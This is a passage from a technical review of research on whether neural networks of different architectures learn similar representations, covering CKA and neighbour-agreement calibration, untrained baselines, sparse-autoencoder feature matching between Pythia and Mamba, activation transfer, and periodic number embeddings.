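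Measured agreement also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), found that neighbour agreement between images and text falls sharply on larger datasets. Shi and colleagues explain that an image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among 16,384 images than among 256, so the larger test requires agreement on finer distinctions. In their experiment, the typical score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement relative to chance rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

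Pythia models that differed only in their random seed agreed about equally well at every dataset size. Pairs of vision models lost some agreement, but less than pairs of a vision model and a language model did. A vision model and a language model thus seem to share broad groupings of inputs, while two seeds of the same model also share the fine detail.

### Neighbours, distances and attributes

CKA and neighbour agreement differ in two ways. CKA includes distant pairs, and it uses exact similarities, whereas neighbour agreement uses only which inputs are nearest to each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences by comparing minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the inputs. Two networks can have the same tree even if the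 links differ in length, so the share of links in common measures large-scale structure without requiring distances to agree.

After calibration, this measure generally rose with model size, as neighbour agreement did. Across the same 204 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.97. You et al. concluded that networks converge on structure at both small and large scales, but much less on geometry, meaning the actual distances.

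Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about large scales. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models' trees, so comparing trees mostly compares nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than they would by chance, but the researchers could not establish that the match improves with size.

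To test geometry, You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as the two networks disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the lengths after rescaling, and τ now sets how strict the test is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link has a weight of 0.91 when τ = 1, 0.39 when τ = 0.1 and almost 0 when τ = 0.01.

| Strictness (τ) | Neighbour agreement that remains | Tree agreement that remains |
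|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

By a rough calculation, we would expect these figures if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15% to 20%. The networks therefore agree approximately on these distances and fail only a test that requires agreement to within about 1%. The trend with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, so larger models do not seem to be converging on precise distances.

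*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why networks would agree more on neighbours than on distances. Suppose a network represents each object as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, such as "furry" or "has wheels". If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two objects depends mainly on the attributes they share. A cat shares more attributes with a dog than with a truck, so any network that has learned these attributes will place the cat nearer the dog. But one network may weight "furry" twice as heavily as another, which changes the distances.

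To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract attributes from models of text, images or both. Neighbours based on these attributes usually agreed better across models than those based on the raw activations, especially when one model processed images and the other text. Subtracting each model's average activation also improved agreement for every pair of models. Among language models and other text models, agreement was higher for common words than for rare ones, as we would expect if more training examples make a representation less noisy.

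These results fit the idea that networks learn the same attributes from similar data, but they don't show how much architecture matters. Bangachev and colleagues tested whether a model's size, depth, width, training data, type of task and year of release predict agreement, but they didn't test its architecture family. Agreement was higher when both models were trained on a large amount of data.

### Untrained networks are similar too

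Shuffling the inputs supplies only half of the null baseline, the score of unrelated activations. The other half is the score of untrained networks.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, made this comparison with 14 language models, all transformers. They gave each model 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and recorded its activations at the last token of each problem.

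| Models | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike on both measures, probably because random networks still process their inputs in a regular way. Attention in an untrained transformer weights tokens fairly evenly, so the activations at the last token are roughly an average of the whole text. Problems with similar wording then get similar activations in every such network. The 800 problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, so even a crude average of the words could sort them into groups.

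Calibration by shuffling cannot remove this kind of similarity, because shuffling breaks the match between the two networks' inputs, while untrained networks still receive the same text. A calibrated score above zero therefore shows that two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways, but not that they learned to do so. The agreement between images and captions is harder to explain by similar inputs, since a photograph and a sentence have no wording or format in common, so it is better evidence of learning than a high score between two language models.

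Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, but this seems to be true only of the later layers. They split each model at the layer where a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The CKA between trained models was 0.875 before this point, about the same as for untrained models, and 0.274 after it.

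The trained models may still have become similar in a new way. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.898 between two trained Pythia models of different sizes, but only 0.059 when the smaller one was untrained. The trained models therefore share something that the untrained one lacks, because they have learned similar things about the text. Untrained networks can also resemble one another, but because they preserve the same surface properties of the text.

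Even learned similarity may have little to do with how models reach their answers. Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on the problems most got wrong and 0.89 on those most got right. If the similarity came from a shared, accurate representation of reality, we would expect it to be highest on problems the models get right.

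They also trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. The models thus share a little information about whether their answers are correct, but they hardly use it, since deleting the information that the probes used changed just 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers.

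### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of these comparisons involved only transformers, and none appears to include a recurrent network or a state-space model. Vision models provide a better test of the effect of architecture, because convolutional networks and transformers can learn the same task from the same images.

In an early comparison, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used CKA to compare every layer of a ResNet with every layer of a vision transformer. They trained most of their models on a collection of 300 million images. The layers matched as follows:

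| Part of the ResNet | Most similar part of the vision transformer |
|---|---|
| Lower half | about the lowest quarter |
| Upper half | about the next third |
| None | about the final third |

The ResNet needed more layers to reach representations that the transformer computed in its early layers. The transformer's last layers had no close match in the ResNet, probably because they mainly update a special token that collects information for classifying the image.

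The researchers traced part of the difference to attention heads, which can use information from the whole image, unlike early convolutions. When they sorted the heads in the transformer's first block by how far away they attended, those that attended to nearby patches were the most similar to the ResNet's early layers, and similarity fell steadily with distance.

When trained only on ImageNet, a far smaller dataset, the larger transformers did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and were much less accurate. So with enough data, a transformer learns some of the local processing that is built into a convolutional network.

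Representations also changed less from layer to layer in the transformers than in the ResNets. Residual connections explain this difference. Both designs have them, but they carried a larger share of the signal in the transformers and so affected the representations more. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the residual connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it.

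Width distorts these scores less, because the researchers used a version of CKA designed to average zero for unrelated layers. But that correction doesn't remove the similarity that untrained networks get from processing the same images.

According to a summary in *The Platonic Defense* (2026), Mahaut and Baroni later found, like Raghu's group, that transformers change their representations more smoothly than convolutional networks do. But they also found that layers at similar depths tend to match best across vision models, whereas Raghu's group had matched the middle of a ResNet to a point only a quarter of the way through a transformer.

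*The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) is the most direct calibrated test so far. It compares 12 vision models trained to tell images apart, including convolutional networks (two ResNets, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet) and transformers (ViT, Swin and DINOv2). With 13,394 ImageNet images, the chance level of similarity was low, and the two families still shared structure after it was subtracted, on both CKA and nearest neighbours. Some similarity between models of this kind therefore does not depend on attention or convolution, but here too, subtracting the chance level does not show how much of that similarity comes from training.

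Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, differed from the other models in this comparison. They are usually transformers, so the training task seems to have separated the models more clearly than the choice between convolution and attention did. Masked autoencoders may differ more in how strongly they represent each attribute than in which attributes they learn. Bangachev and colleagues also found that the raw activations of masked autoencoders matched those of other models poorly, but most of the difference disappeared when they compared attributes extracted with sparse autoencoders.

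## Matching individual features across architectures

To find which features two networks share, researchers take a single unit or feature from one network and search the other for one that responds to the same inputs. A high similarity score between two whole layers does not identify the features they share.

### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Olah's group found curve detectors in four image networks, but all four use convolution, which could explain why they share this feature. Convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image, which suits it to detecting edges and curves because they are small and can appear anywhere. To rule out this explanation, we would need to find the same features in a vision transformer.

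*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes an automatic search that covered both families, using three ResNets, two vision transformers and three image generators. The researchers produced 1,600 images with a generator, ran the other networks on them, and recorded where in each image every unit was active. After resizing these maps to a common size, they calculated the correlation between each unit in the generator and each unit in the other networks. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. A generator unit made the final list if it had such a partner in every other network.

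After the researchers grouped units with similar maps, about 50 shared concepts typically remained. For pictures of people holding a tench (a kind of fish), these included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, and more abstract properties such as contours and shading.

The count of 50 is weak evidence by itself, because mutual matches easily arise by chance. Two units can be each other's closest match even if their correlation is low. If the correlations between two networks with N units each were random numbers, we would still expect about N/2 pairs in which each unit was the other's closest match. We would expect even more pairs in which each unit was among the other's five closest matches.

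The researchers also used the matches to reconstruct and edit images, which is a better test. Given a photograph, they searched for the generator input that would reproduce it. Reconstructions of 5,000 ImageNet photographs were more accurate when the researchers also required the matched units to be active in the same places. They used the same method to turn pictures of dogs into pictures of cats in the same pose. These results would be unlikely if most of the matches were accidents.

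Some visual features therefore appear in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. But the search does not show what share of features the two families have in common. Every match had to include a unit in a generator built mainly from convolutions, so the search would have missed any feature that only vision transformers learn.

### Neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons recur when only the random seed changes. They recorded the activations of every MLP neuron in five versions of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

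As a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons and searched again for the best correlation. The mixtures carry nearly the same information as the originals, so any drop in the best correlation shows that individual neurons correspond, not just whole layers. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average across the four models. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and an average baseline of 0.25 would qualify.

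| Model | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | about 1.3% (1,253 of 98,304) |
| Pythia-160M | 1.26% |

The smaller GPT-2 has about 37,000 neurons, so both sizes have a similar number of universal ones, roughly 1,500 and 1,250. These neurons are usually inactive but occasionally respond strongly, and most have a clear meaning. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and one responds to medical text.

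Similar neurons can also appear in transformers from different developers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of neurons matched across Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared Pythia's neurons with the closest equivalent in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

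### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If 95% or more of neurons have no close counterpart even in a model that differs only in its seed, the models may have learned different things. Or they may have learned the same things and spread them over their neurons differently. This is possible because a network can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three properties of a text that rarely occur together. It can give each property its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

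| Property of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In French | 1 | 0 |
| About law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither unit responds to just one property. Suppose a second network uses the same three directions, all turned by 45 degrees. If the three kinds of text are equally common, the best correlation between unit 1 and any unit in the second network is only 0.71, although both networks represent the same properties. In a layer with hundreds of units, the best correlation can fall much closer to zero.

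A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations x, computes a strength fᵢ for each feature in its dictionary, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the features' directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),  x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts w, b and d to make x̂ close to x while keeping the total of the strengths small, so that only a few features are active at once. In the example, we can set both wᵢ and dᵢ to the direction of property i and leave out the constants bᵢ. For a text about law, x is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product is 1 with the law direction and −0.5 with each of the others. The ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so only the law feature is active, and it rebuilds x exactly.

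The same procedure works in the second network. Its law feature is also 1 for texts about law and 0 for the rest, so the correlation between the two law features is 1. To match features in real models, researchers run both models on the same text, record each feature's strength at every token, and pair each feature with the most strongly correlated feature in the other model.

Researchers do not know the true number of features in a model, and two autoencoders trained on the same activations can divide them into different features. A feature from one model that has no match in another may therefore be missing from the second model's dictionary (the set of features its autoencoder learned) rather than from the model itself.

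### One dictionary for several models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision models, rather than matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Each model had its own encoder and its own direction for each feature, but all three shared the same list of feature strengths. At each training step, they encoded one model's activations and used the resulting strengths to reconstruct the activations of all three. A feature is most useful for this if it represents the same thing in every model.

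The feature strengths computed from one model could partly rebuild the activations of each of the others. Over 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. But when a feature was active in one model, it was active in the other two for the same image patch only 27% to 34% of the time on average. For the roughly 100 most important features, the figure was 50% to 80%.

The researchers conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, citing a correlation of up to 0.89 between a feature's importance and how often it was active in all three models at once. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because the researchers define importance by a feature's average strength, and a feature that is active often tends to score high on both.

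Joint training also favors features that the models share, so some of the agreement could come from the method. To check this, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each model and looked for the shared dictionary's features in it. Between 23% and 38% of the features had a close counterpart, while none of the random directions did. Some of the features are therefore real properties of the individual models. The rest could be products of the joint training, or features that the separate autoencoders missed.

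All three models are vision transformers, so this experiment shows how much features can differ within one architecture family, but it is not evidence about convolutional networks. Only DINOv2, which learns without labels from different views of the same image, had features for perspective lines and the tilt of a scene. SigLIP, which learns to match images with text, had a feature that responded both to star shapes and to the printed word "star".

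### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues made the most careful comparison of a transformer with a state-space model. They used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba-130M, a 24-layer state-space model. Both were trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, with the same tokenizer. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, then compared activations on 1 million tokens of web text.

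| What they matched Pythia's features with | Dictionaries searched | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 12 | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with a different seed | 12 | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 24 | 0.74 |

Mamba falls 0.26 short of a perfect match, but only about 0.02 of that comes with the change of architecture. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the search for a match to each Pythia feature covered 24 Mamba dictionaries but only 12 from the second Pythia. Neighbouring layers of a residual stream hold many of the same features, so the extra dictionaries mostly give more chances to find a feature that one autoencoder missed. Searching only every second Mamba layer would make the comparison fairer.

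A small average difference could also hide a group of features that only transformers have. To check, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia feature's best correlation with a Mamba feature and subtracted its best correlation with a feature in the second Pythia. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features, and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. Positive differences mean that some features had a better match in Mamba than in the second Pythia. Any features that depend on attention are probably among the few with a large negative difference.

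Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For example, a feature from layer 4 of Pythia was most likely to have its match around layer 8 of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

How well a feature matched depended strongly on how simple it was. The researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate each feature's complexity based on the passages that activated it most.

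| Best correlation | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Close to 1 | single tokens, word endings, punctuation marks, digits |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | more complex themes and structures |
| Below 0.2 | no recognisable pattern |

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and most of these close matches were between simple features. Complex features may score lower because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each passage. This also lowers the correlation between two Pythia models, so it does not explain the gap between architectures.

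Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with RWKV, a recurrent language model that also has no attention, although its features matched Pythia's slightly less well than Mamba's did. A model therefore does not need attention to learn most of the features that sparse autoencoders find in a small transformer. Training an LSTM without residual connections on the Pile would help show whether the text alone is enough to produce these features.

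### Is it 99.98% or 5%?

Two later studies of Mamba-130M reported very different degrees of overlap with transformers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) found that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer.

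| | Wang and colleagues | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
| Layers compared | all | one middle layer of each | not stated for this figure |
| Size of each dictionary | 24,576 | 12,288 (Mamba), 32,768 (Pythia) | 230 |
| Test of a match | highest correlation | highest overlap, at least 0.35 | not stated |
| Seed baseline | yes | no | no |

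Nagaraj and colleagues recorded whether each feature was active at each token, but not how strongly. Using 10 million tokens from Wikipedia, they scored each pair of Mamba and Pythia features by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. They kept the highest score for each Mamba feature.

These best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. The researchers chose 0.35 as the cut-off for alignment after looking at this range, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features exceeded it. Even the highest score, 0.411, is not a close match. If both features in that pair are active equally often, each is inactive at about 42% of the tokens where the other is active.

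Whether 0.35 is even better than chance depends on how often the features are active. Suppose two unrelated features are each active at a random 60% of tokens. Both are active at 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of tokens, and at least one is active at 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. Their score is 0.36/0.84, or 0.43, which is higher than every score in the study. For two unrelated features that are each active at a share p of tokens, the score is p/(2 − p):

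| Share of tokens at which each feature is active | Score by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.43 |

A single feature that is nearly always active could also produce scores in this range. If a Pythia feature is active at every token, a Mamba feature active at 38% of tokens scores 0.38 with it, regardless of what either feature represents. One such Pythia feature could be the best match for thousands of Mamba features.

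Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features were active. If features were active at 1% of tokens, a score of 0.35 would be far above chance, but we would also expect some nearly perfect matches, at least for features that respond to a single token, and there were none. The narrow range of scores suggests that many features were active at a large share of tokens. The researchers acknowledge that they have no baseline for chance and that the larger Pythia dictionary may have inflated the scores. They could measure the chance level by shifting one model's record by a few thousand tokens and searching for the best matches again. Until someone does this, the 99.98% figure is not evidence that the two models share features.

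The study's evidence for a difference between the models is also weak. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and times in tables, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the times. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba has to combine unrelated patterns because its state has a fixed size. But Mamba's dictionary had less than half as many features as Pythia's, and they concede that a smaller dictionary may also combine patterns that a larger one would separate.

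The 5% figure has different problems. Mohan and colleagues were mainly trying to improve Mamba by amplifying some of its activations, and they mention the figure in an appendix without explaining what makes a feature transferable. They also report an "activation similarity" of 0.78 and a "functional similarity" of 0.23 between the two models, and infer that features that look alike often encode different information. They may be right, but without a definition of functional similarity, we cannot tell how far the numbers support this inference.

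Their comparison also differs from Wang's in ways that would reduce the overlap. They trained GPT-2 Small on Wikitext-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, so the two models differed in training data as well as architecture. Their autoencoder compressed 768 activations into 230 numbers, which summarizes the activations but limits how well it can separate features in superposition. They also had no seed baseline, so we don't know whether two copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds would have done better than 5%.

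The two percentages therefore do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. One is the share of features that exceed a low threshold for being active at the same time, and the other is the share that pass an unstated test, apparently of whether they do the same job. Wang's result is a better guide to how similar the features are, but it too is based only on when features are active. Wang and colleagues tested what the models use their features for in only one case, a circuit that copies repeated text.

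### Moving activations between models

A stricter test of whether two models share representations is to move an activation from one into the other and check whether it has the expected effect. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried this with whole activation vectors instead of single features, using Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5. All four are transformers, but in FLAN-T5's encoder each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

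Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small MLP to translate a middle-layer activation from one model into the corresponding activation of another. He tested it on 20 new questions by checking whether each translated activation was closer to the target model's activation for that question than to its activations for the other 19. The translation succeeded 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs among Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, but only 5% of the time from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which is the rate expected from guessing.

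He then inserted translated activations into the target model as it generated text. The target model received only the prompt "Answer:", and he replaced its activation at the end of that prompt with the translated activation for a question it had not seen. A trial succeeded if the target model's representation of the generated text was closer to that question than to any of the other 19. As a control, he inserted the activation for a different question.

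| Source and target | Success with the right question's activation | Success with a different question's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

The positive result for Qwen2 and Phi-3 is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). It comes from 7 successes in 30 trials, which used 10 questions three times each, so as few as three questions could account for all seven successes. Even the successful outputs rarely contained the right answer. After receiving the activation for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, Phi-3 wrote about how many legs animals have. The activation seems to have carried the question's general subject but not its exact content.

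This experiment shows that a good match between activations does not guarantee the same effect on a model's output. Translations from Qwen2 identified the right question slightly more often in Mistral (50%) than in Phi-3 (45%), but they influenced the generated text only in Phi-3. This may be because Mistral is larger, or because the layer that Cárdenas Piepereit chose for the insertion did not suit it, rather than because the two models represent different things. The experiment cannot settle the disagreement about Mamba, because it included no state-space model and did not isolate individual features.

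## Number representations that look alike but differ in use

An activation translated from one model can closely match the target model's own activation and still have no effect on that model's output. Similarly, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periodic pattern in how every language model they examined represents numbers, but only some of the models also arranged numbers so that a simple calculation could use the pattern.

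### A pattern that needs no model

A language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called its embedding. Llama 3, for example, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. If we take the same entry from each of these numbers' embeddings, in numerical order, we get a sequence of 1,000 values, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. A wave with period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with period 10 has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit.

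For N numbers with embeddings e(n), the strength of the pattern at period T is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πiνn),  Φ_T = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖²

where ν is a wave's frequency. Φ_T adds up all the waves that repeat every T numbers.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in Mamba, in LSTMs, and in classical word vectors such as GloVe, which have no layers. They found the same peaks when they replaced the embeddings with a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

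The counts are periodic because people prefer round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) counted 14,819 uses of 100 in a collection of British English, compared with 881 of 99 and 429 of 101. In the paper's statistical model, being a multiple of ten makes a number about 12 times as frequent as others of similar size, even without any further roundness, while being a multiple of five makes almost no difference by itself. A preference for multiples of ten is enough to produce all three peaks, since a spike at every tenth number is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. An embedding that recorded only how common each number is would therefore have the same peaks.

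### Why a peak is not enough

To make use of last digits, a network needs to be able to tell numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 4. A linear probe tests whether the embeddings allow this. More generally, it tries to read off a number's remainder after division by T, which for T = 10 is the last digit. Fu's group proved a theorem about how the probe's success relates to the peak:

- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance.
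- However large Φ_T is, there are embeddings with that much power for which the best linear probe is as close to chance as we like.

This is because Φ_T depends only on the average embedding of each class, where a class is all the numbers with the same remainder. Φ_T divided by N equals the spread of these averages, regardless of how widely the embeddings within a class scatter around their average.

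The first part of the theorem holds for probes trained in the usual ways, but not for every possible probe. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, so Φ₂ is zero, yet the rule "positive means odd" is right for four of the six numbers. A probe fitted to these numbers by logistic regression or least squares would not find that rule.

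For the second part, the researchers constructed embeddings that consist of a single number:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

Here r is the remainder when we divide n by T, and m is the whole-number part of n/T. The table shows the numbers 0 to 8 with T = 3 and A = 10.

| Remainder r | Numbers | Embeddings if B = 1 | Embeddings if B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 100, 200 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 110, 210 |
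| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 20, 21, 22 | 20, 120, 220 |

With B = 1, cutting the line at 5 and 15 separates the classes perfectly. With B = 100, the classes alternate along the line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most three intervals, one for each class, so it gets at most five of the nine numbers right. If we continue the pattern to 3,000 numbers, its best possible accuracy is 33.4%, barely above chance. But in both columns, the class averages are 10 apart and Φ₃ is 600.

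The ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them falls from 100 to 0.01. Real embeddings have many entries, so a probe can be trained to find a direction in which this ratio is high. A large peak is useless to the probe only if the spread within classes is much larger than the spread between them in every direction.

### Four architectures trained on the same text

Fu and colleagues trained four networks from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text to find out which ones separate the classes. The transformer, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet each had about 320 million parameters, and the LSTM had 232 million. Gated DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network that, like Mamba-2, carries a fixed-size state from token to token.

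They scored each probe by its agreement above chance:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

κ is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. For last digits, a κ of 85% means the probe is right about 87% of the time. The table gives κ for last digits with two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights to reduce its errors. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, and Muon is newer.

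| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not tested | about 0 |

The LSTM's spectrum had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer's, but the ratio of between-class to within-class spread in its embeddings was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum was also very similar to that of the raw token counts, which suggests that its embeddings encoded little information about numbers except how common they are.

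An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better, and Fu's group concluded that the cause was the architecture rather than the network's capacity. But recurrence can't be the cause, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent. Unlike the other three models, the LSTM had no residual connections or normalisation, and it had only about 55% as many weights outside its embeddings.

When the researchers added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM, κ rose from chance to 85% for telling odd from even and to 39% for identifying last digits. The scatter within classes also became more uniform across directions, as the ratio of its variance in the widest direction to that in the narrowest fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

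So the networks in this study differ by whether they have residual connections, not by whether they use attention or recurrence. Residual connections made the functions of random MLPs simpler, and here they changed what a trained network represents. They may have done so indirectly, by making a deep LSTM easier to train. Comparing LSTMs with and without them at the same prediction error would test this. Residual connections don't explain everything, since the improved LSTM was still well behind the transformer on last digits. And word2vec, a classical method that learns word vectors without stacked layers, reached 29% on the same text.

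The optimiser mattered about as much as the choice among the three successful architectures. Switching from Muon to AdamW lowered the transformer's score by 13 points and raised Mamba-2's by about 3, so the transformer ranks first with Muon and Mamba-2 ranks first with AdamW. A 3-point difference may be no larger than the difference between two random seeds. Still, someone who tried only one optimiser could easily have attributed the ranking to attention.

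A score can be low even when the information is present. For the transformer trained with Muon, κ was 85.4% for remainders modulo 10 but only 63.5% for remainders modulo 5, although the last digit determines both. To find the remainder modulo 5, a linear probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, even if the two groups lie far apart.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and removed information about numbers from its training. In some runs they changed the text, and in others they only limited how many tokens, or how many numbers, were available to the model at once.

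| Change | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The peaks remained after every change, including the final one, which leaves only the frequencies of numbers to learn. But the separation of last digits depends on several sources of information, including other nearby numbers and the surrounding words. For instance, writers put "about" before 50 more often than before 53, and swapping the numbers destroys such associations.

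The researchers further trained the original transformer and the one from the last row on addition, and the original learned much faster. This is only weak evidence that separating the classes helps a network calculate, because the random replacements had also removed everything else a network could learn from the text about particular numbers.

Training on arithmetic alone can produce the same structure. In one experiment, transformers learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into groups of three. To add 123,456 and 200,700, the model adds 456 and 700, writes 156 as the last token and carries 1. Each output token is therefore a sum that wraps around at 1,000, which is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10. With either optimiser, the models separated numbers almost perfectly by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one token,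 nothing wrapped around, and the probes stayed near chance. In this case the peaks also varied with the optimiser and the random seed, although the architecture was the same.

In larger pretrained models, the difference between families disappears for last digits. Fu's group tested eight models, none of them an LSTM, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. κ for last digits was above 99% in all eight, including two Mamba models. For remainders modulo 7, κ was near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where it was 84%.

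### Co-occurrence as a source of geometry

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of how text could produce such structure. They wanted to explain why language models place the months on a circle. Word-vector methods such as word2vec give two words a dot product close to the co-occurrence quantity that Huh's group proposed for a shared representation. This quantity is zero when the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. In Wikipedia, its value for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

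That symmetry is enough to produce a circle. For example, suppose the quantity is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these dot products, and they lie on a circle in the order of the seasons. Karkada and colleagues proved a general version for word vectors, in which every component is a sine or cosine wave around the year. When the quantity falls off with distance as it does in real text, the slowest waves are the strongest, so the two main components form a circle.

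The months still formed a circle even when the researchers deleted all the information about which months occur together. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and a month's associations with them are enough to place it on the circle. The predicted shapes also matched the internal representations of large language models, and the researchers suggest that the principles behind these shapes do not depend on architecture.

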